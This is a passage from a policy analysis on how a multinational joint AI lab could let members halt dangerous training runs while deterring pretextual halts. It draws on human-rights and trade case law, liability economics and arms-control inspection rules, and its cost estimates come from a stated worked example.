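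The European Court of Human Rights no longer presumes good faith. It still requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but it accepts circumstantial evidence and can draw inferences when a government withholds documents only the government has. Its *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) cites at least 27 judgments that found a violation, 21 of them from *Merabishvili* onward. Finnerty and Çalı count 80 judgments from 2004 to 2024 in which applicants invoked Article 18.

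Easier proof probably explains some of the increase, but the Court also had more abuses to judge. Azerbaijan committed eleven of the 27 violations, and the Court found a pattern of arrests of government critics there. A joint lab would have far fewer cases to establish a pattern from.

Motive remains hard to prove. Eight of the 17 judges in *Merabishvili* dissented from the finding on Article 18 and wanted a stricter standard of proof. In the more recent *Imanov v. Azerbaijan*, discussed on the blog Strasbourg Observers (2026), the Court found that Azerbaijan had violated two other rights but did not find an improper motive.

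Some critics think the test lets too many governments escape. Finnerty and Çalı call Article 18 "at best, a partially defective smoke detector" because it catches only pronounced abuses. The Court has held that a prosecution on genuine charges should go ahead even if it benefits the suspect's business rivals. By that reasoning, a rival AI program at home would justify a closer look at a halt but would not prove a pretext.

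### A security claim at the World Trade Organization

Trade law requires much less of a government that claims to be protecting its security. After 2014, Russia restricted road and rail shipments from Ukraine that crossed Russian territory on the way to countries such as Kazakhstan. When Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), Russia invoked a rule that lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the WTO had no right to review its claim.

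The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed. It held that the emergency must really exist and that the country must act in good faith. But Russia only had to state its security interests clearly enough to show that they were real, and its restrictions only had to be a plausible way to protect them. The panel let Russia decide whether the restrictions were necessary.

Russia said little about the emergency except that it had begun in 2014, involved Ukraine, affected the border, had led other countries to impose sanctions, and was public knowledge. That was enough for Russia to win. The conflict was obvious, and the panel said a country would have to explain itself more fully if its emergency was further removed from war.

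A joint lab that copied this test would almost never punish an honest member. It would also miss most bad-faith halts, because a member can nearly always name a plausible danger from a frontier model.

Governments can still fail the test. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia had a real security dispute with Qatar, but found that the dispute had nothing to do with Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company pirating Qatari sports broadcasts. In 2022 panels rejected the US security defense of its steel and aluminum tariffs because they found no international emergency that was serious enough. Neither finding required proof of a secret motive. The US rejected the 2022 rulings and appealed them to a WTO body that had no judges, so they had little practical effect.

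### Punishing unreasonable halts

A tribunal could ignore motive and ask whether a reasonable government with the same evidence would have stopped the training run. The standard would have to be low, since a halt can be worthwhile even when the danger is only 3% likely. A member would fail to meet it if it had no test result, no credible source and no account of how the model could cause harm.

This rule would also catch honest but careless members, such as those whose scientists misread a test. It would catch a few genuine halts too, mostly by members that acted on a correct hunch or on intelligence they could not disclose. Punishing carelessness may improve members' testing, but punishing a correct hunch would be a serious mistake.

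A test that checks only whether the stated reason for a halt is valid would miss a well-prepared pretext. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that police who see a driver break a traffic law can stop the car even if their real aim is to look for drugs. Since most drivers break some traffic law sooner or later, the rule makes many pretextual stops legal. Similarly, a member of a joint lab that runs hundreds of tests will find an alarming-looking result that it could use to justify a halt.

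American competition law combines the two approaches. Under *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a court deciding whether a lawsuit was a sham considers whether the company sued to hurt a competitor only if no reasonable litigant could have expected to win. This protects anyone with a reasonable case, and a baseless case is evidence of a bad motive. Suppose a third of pretextual halts and 5% of honest ones have no reasonable basis. In the worked example, that would be 10 pretextual halts and 3.5 honest ones, so a baseless halt would have a 74% chance of being a pretext before the tribunal considered any other evidence.

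A joint lab could use the same two steps. Honest but careless members would have a second chance to clear themselves, and the lab would not have to examine motive in most genuine halts. It still could not punish the two-thirds of pretextual halts that had a reasonable basis.

### Inferring intent from repeated halts

The European Court of Human Rights looks for patterns when a government repeatedly restricts the same person's rights. Russia arrested the opposition politician Alexei Navalny seven times in two years at public gatherings, and the Court considered the arrests together. The Court explains in its guide that a purpose that seemed legitimate at first may become less plausible over time.

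False halts alone would establish a pattern of bad faith very slowly. Suppose 30% of the members that halt are always abusers and the others are always honest. If reviewers clear five of a member's halted runs in a row, the chance that it is an abuser rises only from 30% to 40%, because reviewers also clear most runs halted in good faith. A rule that convicted members after five false halts would therefore convict more honest members than abusers. Cautious governments and those that tested models more often than others would be most at risk.

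Suspicious timing is more useful evidence. If reviewers clear two halted runs and both halts came on suspicious dates, the chance of abuse rises to 89%. But some members quarrel with the project constantly, so any halt they make is likely to follow a dispute. If such a member's honest halts come on suspicious dates 30% of the time, the chance of abuse given the same record is only 48%. The tribunal would therefore have to compare the dates of the halts with the member's usual pattern of disputes.

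Waiting for a pattern also means that the first halt called on a pretext goes unpunished and the second costs the lab another $3 billion. If a threat to halt succeeds, there is no pattern to find because the halt never takes place.

### Making the member prove its good faith

The lab could instead require the member to prove its motive was honest, since the member has the evidence. This would catch abusers that had destroyed their records or could not explain the date of the halt. It would also catch honest members that kept poor records or that halted because of secrets an ally had forbidden them to share.

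The outcome would depend heavily on the standard of proof. In the worked example, a member has a 68% chance of being honest if reviewers have cleared its run. That member would win without further evidence if it only had to show that it was more likely than not to be honest, but it would need more evidence to meet a 75% standard. Under the higher standard, the lab could punish most of the 64 honest members whose runs looked safe.

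A milder rule would require the member to produce evidence but still require the lab to prove bad faith. The tribunal could ask for particular documents and draw an inference against the member if it refused without a good explanation, as the European Court can. To protect secrets, the tribunal could let only a few reviewers with security clearances read the documents. A member acting on an ally's intelligence might still have to refuse, so the tribunal should not find bad faith on the basis of a refusal alone.

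### Preserving evidence at the time

Many of these problems would be smaller if the evidence from the day of the halt still existed. The treaty could require the member to record what it knew, what it feared, which officials it consulted and what would persuade it to resume. Instead of revealing the documents immediately, the member could give the lab a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters even one letter. If a dispute followed, the member could show the files to cleared reviewers, who would recompute the code to check that the files had not changed.

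The lab would also have to keep evidence, including the model's checkpoint, the logs and all test results. If it resumed training and deleted the old checkpoint, nobody could examine the model that had frightened the member. With the checkpoint, investigators could repeat the tests, or continue the training in an isolated data center to see whether the danger appeared. Continuing the training would be expensive and might be dangerous, but it is the closest the lab could come to learning what would have happened without the halt.

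These records would also help reviewers avoid hindsight bias. One group could judge whether the halt was reasonable using only the original file, without knowing whether the run later proved safe.

If the lab punished members for missing records, it would punish some that halted training in good faith but in a hurry. A government that believes it has minutes to act should not have to stop and collect documents. The treaty could give members 48 hours after a halt to deposit the file and could excuse small gaps in it.

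A well-kept file would help clear an honest member more than it would help expose a careful abuser, because a dishonest member would still choose what to put in its file. It could include the alarming test and leave out the industry ministry's memo, or give the real instructions by telephone. Honest officials might also stop writing frankly about commercial interests if they expected a tribunal to read their notes.

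## Can checks and penalties be combined?

Penalties will miss many pretexts because a careful abuser can keep its real motive out of the file. A quick review can limit what the abuser gains, even without finding the motive, by lifting a weakly justified halt after a few days. Economists have studied a similar combination in accident law since the 1980s, where safety rules apply beforehand and lawsuits follow any harm.

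### Why use both?

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers firms that can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. Each firm knows how much harm its accident would do, but the regulator can't tell the firms apart. Suppose three factories could cause accidents costing $1 million, $5 million and $9 million. The regulator must set one standard for all three, and the best it can do alone is to require the level of care that suits the average harm, $5 million. That is too strict for the first factory and too lax for the third.

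Lawsuits make use of what each factory knows, but they work badly if some victims never sue or the factory can't pay. If the chance of a lawsuit is 80%, the most dangerous factory behaves as if an accident would cost it $7.2 million, which still makes it more careful than the standard requires. When both tools are in force, the threat of lawsuits determines how careful that factory is. The standard then matters only for the other two factories, so the regulator can lower the standard. In Shavell's model, combining the tools is better than using either alone, unless lawsuits are so weak that they add nothing to the standard or work so perfectly that no standard is needed.

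Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to use both, since firms may not know how much care a court will demand. In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) explained that extra care makes an accident less likely and also makes a court less likely to find the firm negligent. If the court's standard is only slightly uncertain, a little more care greatly improves the firm's chances of avoiding liability, so the firm takes too much care. If the standard is very unpredictable, more care hardly improves those chances, and the firm takes too little. A safety rule can correct the problem, and it too should be milder than a rule used alone.

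Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected to both arguments. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, a safety rule alone could produce the best result, so there is no reason to add lawsuits. Shavell's result depends on courts never adjusting damages to account for victims who don't sue. If one victim in five never sues, courts could multiply damages by 1.25 in the cases they hear. Schmitz showed that with this correction, and if all firms were equally wealthy, combining rules and lawsuits would never work better than using the better of the two alone. The combination can work better if wealth varies, because the rule controls firms that are too poor to pay damages, and lawsuits give rich firms a reason to do more than the rule requires.

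Schmitz's argument fits a joint lab best, because under the Intelsat for AGI plan the lab could collect a penalty from a small founder but not from the US. Schmitz notes that if the rules could depend on wealth, poor firms would face only the safety standard and rich ones only lawsuits, which might violate equal treatment under the law. A similar treaty would screen American halts in advance and punish abuse by other members afterward. The US would be unlikely to sign it, so a treaty with the same rules for every member would need both screening and penalties.

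These models don't settle whether a member that passes the check should be safe from punishment. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that obeying a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, studied accidents whose victims can't be fully compensated, such as fatal ones. They found that the safety rule should be laxer than the negligence standard, so a firm could obey the rule and still lose in court. A quick and lenient review of a halt would also prove little about good faith. A reasonable compromise would protect any member whose halt the reviewers approved, unless that member had fabricated its evidence.

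### How a quick review makes penalties easier to set

In the earlier example, a month's delay was worth $1 billion to an abuser, and the penalty had to be between $5 billion and $8 billion to deter abuse without deterring an honest member. Suppose a reviewer also checks each halt, taking five days while training is stopped, and rejects 10% of genuine halts and passes 20% of false ones. A false halt now lasts ten days on average instead of 30. If the value of a delay is proportional to its length, the abuser's gain falls to about $330 million.

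Protecting approved halts lowers the abuser's chance of punishment from 20% to 16%, but a penalty of $2.1 billion is now enough to deter it. The upper limit on the penalty rises slightly, to about $9.9 billion, because an honest member also has some chance of approval. A penalty of $3 billion would therefore deter the abuser. Leaving aside the cost of idle chips, it would deter only those honest members that put the danger below about 3%, and the lab would lose little without their halts.

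This is the most encouraging result for combining the two tools, but it depends on a tribunal that wrongly punishes only 5% of the honest members whose halts it examines. If it punished 20%, the upper limit would fall to about $2.5 billion, leaving almost no range.

Economists call checking a claim *costly verification* when the check uses up resources. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) studies a superior who deals with a better-informed subordinate, such as a division manager who always wants a larger budget. If checking uses few enough resources, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The manager can spend up to the threshold without explanation but has to accept a check to spend more. Under such a rule, a member of a joint lab could call a short halt on its own authority but would need a review to extend it.

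### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Two weapons treaties let each member demand an inspection on another member's territory, a right that a hostile government could abuse. Both allow a check on the demand beforehand and penalties for abuse, but they differ on what happens if the other members can't agree.

The first is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member can request a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member country. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, a board of 41 member countries, vote against it within 12 hours. They can do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the requesting country nor the country it suspects can vote, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors. Afterward, the Council considers whether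 the requesting country abused its right. If so, the Council must examine whether that country should bear any of the costs.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, requires approval before an inspection. According to FAS's *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty's text, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote for the inspection within 96 hours of the request. If the Council rejects the request as frivolous or abusive, or ends the inspection for that reason, it can make the requesting country pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that country's rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council.

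In a joint lab with nine members, the other eight would vote on a halt. Scaled to this group, the chemical rule would require seven votes to block the halt, and the nuclear rule would require six to approve it. Suppose each voter independently supports 60% of genuine halts and 20% of false ones, like the reviewers on the earlier panel. The chemical rule would then block fewer than 1% of genuine halts and half of the false ones, and would cost $143 billion per 100 halts. The nuclear rule would block nearly every false halt but also 68% of the genuine ones, and would cost $685 billion. Honoring all 100 halts would cost $270 billion. These totals exclude the time spent voting. Governments would also influence one another, and most would have invested in the training run, so the chemical rule would probably block more genuine halts than estimated here.

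The nuclear negotiators knew that requiring approval in advance could defeat an inspection. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the US and most Western delegations wanted quick access because evidence of an explosion can disappear. The US preferred to let inspections go ahead unless a majority of the Council objected. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel were among those that worried about harassment and spying on military sites, and they wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds or three-quarters of the Council.

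The chair of the talks proposed a simple majority in favor, which the US said it could accept. China refused, and in August 1996 the US accepted a threshold of 30 votes, four more than a simple majority. Both countries had said the inspection rules could break the treaty.

It is less clear why the chemical treaty could keep the opposite default. The reason may be partly the evidence available. The test-ban treaty provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations, so members of its Council could see the same data before voting. No similar network can detect a hidden stock of nerve agent, and a country that suspects one may have only its own intelligence as evidence. A halt resembles the chemical case because members would often disagree about the evidence or be unable to see it.

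### A right that nobody has used

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, confirmed this in its July 2025 *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, and it still trains inspectors for the job. Mathews, who wrote about the convention's first review conference in 2003, reports that some people had expected at least three or four requests a year.

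One explanation is that countries had gentler options. The US suspected some members of violations but preferred to raise the matter with them privately, and said this often worked. Governments have also asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The OPCW cannot begin an investigation on its own initiative (OPCW, 2025).

Politics probably discouraged requests too. At the 2003 conference, China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted challenge inspections to be a last resort. Britain said there that it would not wait for consultations if its concerns were serious and urgent enough, but it has never made a request either. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in Syria in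 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

The risk of paying for an inspection is unlikely to have deterred rich countries from demanding one for 28 years. A government that demands an inspection is publicly accusing another government, may have to reveal its intelligence, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. A member that halts a training run would face the same embarrassment, and would anger eight partners instead of one suspect. The treaty's record is therefore a reason to worry that members would halt too rarely, even without penalties. It is less useful for predicting abuse, because a halt, unlike an inspection, would give a country's own companies a month to catch up.

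### Comparing the designs

The designs in the running example can be compared using the same five-day reviewer. The average cost per halt is $10 billion if every halt is blocked and $2.7 billion if every halt is honored.

With the reviewer, the average cost per halt includes two kinds of mistake:

- Rejecting genuine halts costs 10% × 10% × $100 billion, or $1.00 billion.
- Passing false halts costs 90% × 20% × $3 billion, or $0.54 billion.

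If training continues during the review, each genuine halt that the reviewer approves also comes after five more days of danger. Those halts are 9% of the total, so the delay adds 9% × $5 billion, or $0.45 billion. Screening first therefore costs $1.99 billion. If training stops during the review, the lab pays for five idle days for each false halt that the reviewer rejects. Those halts are 72% of the total, so the idle time adds 72% × $0.5 billion, or $0.36 billion. Stop-first review therefore costs $1.90 billion.

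Now suppose penalties prevent half of the false halts but deter one genuine halt in ten. Under stop-first review, the cost of false halts falls from $0.90 billion to $0.45 billion. The deterred genuine halts cost $1.00 billion, and the reviewer's mistakes on the remaining ones cost $0.90 billion. The total is $2.35 billion, so these penalties do more harm than good.

Review and punishment partly overlap, since both reduce the cost of false halts. Once a quick review has cut the average cost of a false halt from $3 billion to $1 billion, preventing one saves less. Penalties that halve false halts then help only if they deter fewer than one genuine halt in 20, and even penalties that prevented every false halt would only break even if they deterred one genuine halt in ten. The same penalties would help a lab without a reviewer, reducing the cost of honoring every halt from $2.70 billion to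 $2.35 billion.

The table shows how the average cost per halt, in billions of dollars, changes with the danger and the cost of delay. The last column takes the earlier estimate of $18 billion for a false halt, which includes lost benefits and the risk that the lab breaks up, and spreads it evenly over 30 days.

| Design | Standing example | Daily chance of disaster is 0.01% | Daily chance of disaster is 0.3% | False halt costs $18 billion |
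|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block every halt | 10.00 | 1.00 | 30.00 | 10.00 |
| Honor every halt | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 16.20 |
| Screen first | 1.99 | 0.69 | 4.89 | 4.69 |
| Stop first | 1.90 | 1.00 | 3.90 | 6.40 |
| Screen first, with penalties | 2.58 | 0.50 | 7.19 | 3.93 |
| Stop first, with penalties | 2.35 | 0.64 | 6.15 | 4.60 |

Stop-first review is the cheapest design only in the first column. With the other figures unchanged, it is cheapest when the daily chance of disaster in a dangerous run is between 0.08% and about 0.2%. Above that range, the lab should honor every halt, because even a fairly good reviewer's mistakes cost more than the idle chips. Below it, screening first is better, and below about 0.03% the lab should also add penalties. Nobody can estimate the daily chance this precisely, so the drafters can't choose a design from the table alone.

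The share of halts that are genuine matters just as much. Screening first is better than stopping first if fewer than about 8% of halts are genuine, and honoring every halt is best if more than about 17% are. In the standing example, a stop-first reviewer who rejected more than 18% of genuine halts, or took more than 16 days, would be worse than no reviewer.

A shorter review would help whichever figures are right, because the difference between screening first and stopping first is proportional to the length of the review. If the reviewer could reach the same verdicts in one day, that difference would shrink by four-fifths in every column. Paying for resident reviewers who already know the model may therefore be more useful than arguing about whether to stop during the review.

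### A layered design

Iran and Australia each proposed a compromise during the test-ban talks that would suit a joint lab. Both split an inspection into a short phase that was easy to start and a longer one that was harder to approve. In Iran's version, the short phase would go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council objected, while the long one would need approval from two-thirds. The final treaty kept some of this idea. Inspectors report within 25 days and then continue unless a majority of the Council objects, but they need a majority's approval to stay beyond 60 days or to drill for samples.

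A joint lab could apply the same principle to halts:

| Stage | What the member must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 5 | A short written claim that names the hazard | The member alone |
| Days 6 to 30 | A credible possibility of disaster | Two of five reviewers can keep the run stopped |
| Days 31 to 120 | New evidence, or a fault that engineers have not fixed | Three of five reviewers, every 30 days |
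| After day 120 | A specific fault that remains dangerous | Four of five reviewers, every 30 days |

The reviewers would work during the first five days, while training was stopped. If they missed their deadline, the halt would continue to day 30, but extending it past then would require their approval.

The burden is heavier because of what the lab learns during the halt. The five-day reviewer would approve nine genuine halts and 18 false ones out of every 100, so a third of the approved halts would be genuine. Suppose engineers have an even chance of finding a real fault in each 30-day period. If they find nothing, the chance that the run is dangerous falls from a third to 20% after the first period, 11% after the second, 5.9% after the third and 3.0% after the fourth. Another 30 days of searching is worthwhile only while the chance is above about 5.7%, so without new evidence the lab should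 resume training after 120 days.

The reviewers should be lenient at the start. If the member would otherwise get a halt of fewer than 19 days, the five-day reviewer in the example does more harm by rejecting genuine halts than good by cutting false ones short. This assumes the shorter halt would still give engineers time to find the fault. Halac and Yared's threshold also supports leniency, and an unreliable check is a reason to set the threshold higher.

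Penalties would apply only to clear or repeated abuse, such as fabricated test results, a leaked order to invent a danger, or several halts with no reasonable basis. Members whose halts were approved would not be penalized unless they had lied to the reviewers. These penalties would miss most pretexts, but they could be useful without catching many. If they prevented 20% of false halts and deterred only 1% of genuine ones, the average cost under stop-first review would fall from $1.90 billion to $1.81 billion.

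The five-day limit also weakens threats. A member that demands a larger share of the profits can threaten the others with a guaranteed loss of only $500 million, rather than $3 billion, so they may prefer to refuse and leave the matter to the reviewers.

### How the design could fail

Without a limit, a member could call another five-day halt each time the reviewers rejected the last one, keeping the lab stopped all year at a cost of $36.5 billion. The treaty could give each member one immediate halt per run and restore it only if the reviewers approved the halt. After a rejection, that member could halt training again only once the reviewers had approved its next claim. If all nine members used their immediate halts on pretexts and the reviewers rejected every one, the run would lose at most 45 days, or $4.5 billion.

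This limit would sometimes hurt an honest member. A government that raised a false alarm in March and found a real danger in June would have to wait for the reviewers, and five more days of training on a dangerous run have an expected cost of $5 billion. The government could ask another member to use its halt, so training would continue only if none of the other eight was both able and willing to act. The rule is still reasonable for a second claim that looks somewhat less credible than average, because training should continue during a five-day review if the chance of danger is below about 8%.

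A more serious threat is that the majority could capture the review panel. If it appointed reviewers who rejected every halt, the average cost would rise to $10.45 billion, slightly worse than having no right to halt, because the lab would also pay for five idle days each time. With reviewers who approved every halt, the average cost would be only $2.7 billion. If the majority has more than about a 9% chance of controlling the panel, the lab in the running example would do better to have no reviewers and honor every 30-day halt.

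The voting rule offers some protection. Two of the five reviewers can keep a run stopped until day 30, so anyone who wants to lift the halt before then has to control four. Refusing an extension would take only three, so the protection is weaker for a fault that takes months to fix. Halts against a takeover of the lab would still be exempt from review.

A member could also stop the run and then quit to avoid a penalty. To discourage this, the lab could freeze the member's stake until the tribunal rules, and the treaty could require a notice period longer than the longest inquiry. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave on 90 days' notice, which might be too short to investigate a government's motives. The reviewers should finish examining the halt even if the member has left, since a government might quit because it thinks the model is dangerous. If they find the member's claim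 credible, the run should stay stopped, and another member could take over the request for an extension.

None of this would work well if the US quit. The lab could formally freeze the American stake, but half of the lab's computing capacity would still be in the US. Even if the remaining members could keep the finished model locked, they could not stop the US from starting a new training run on the same chips unless their kill switches still worked.
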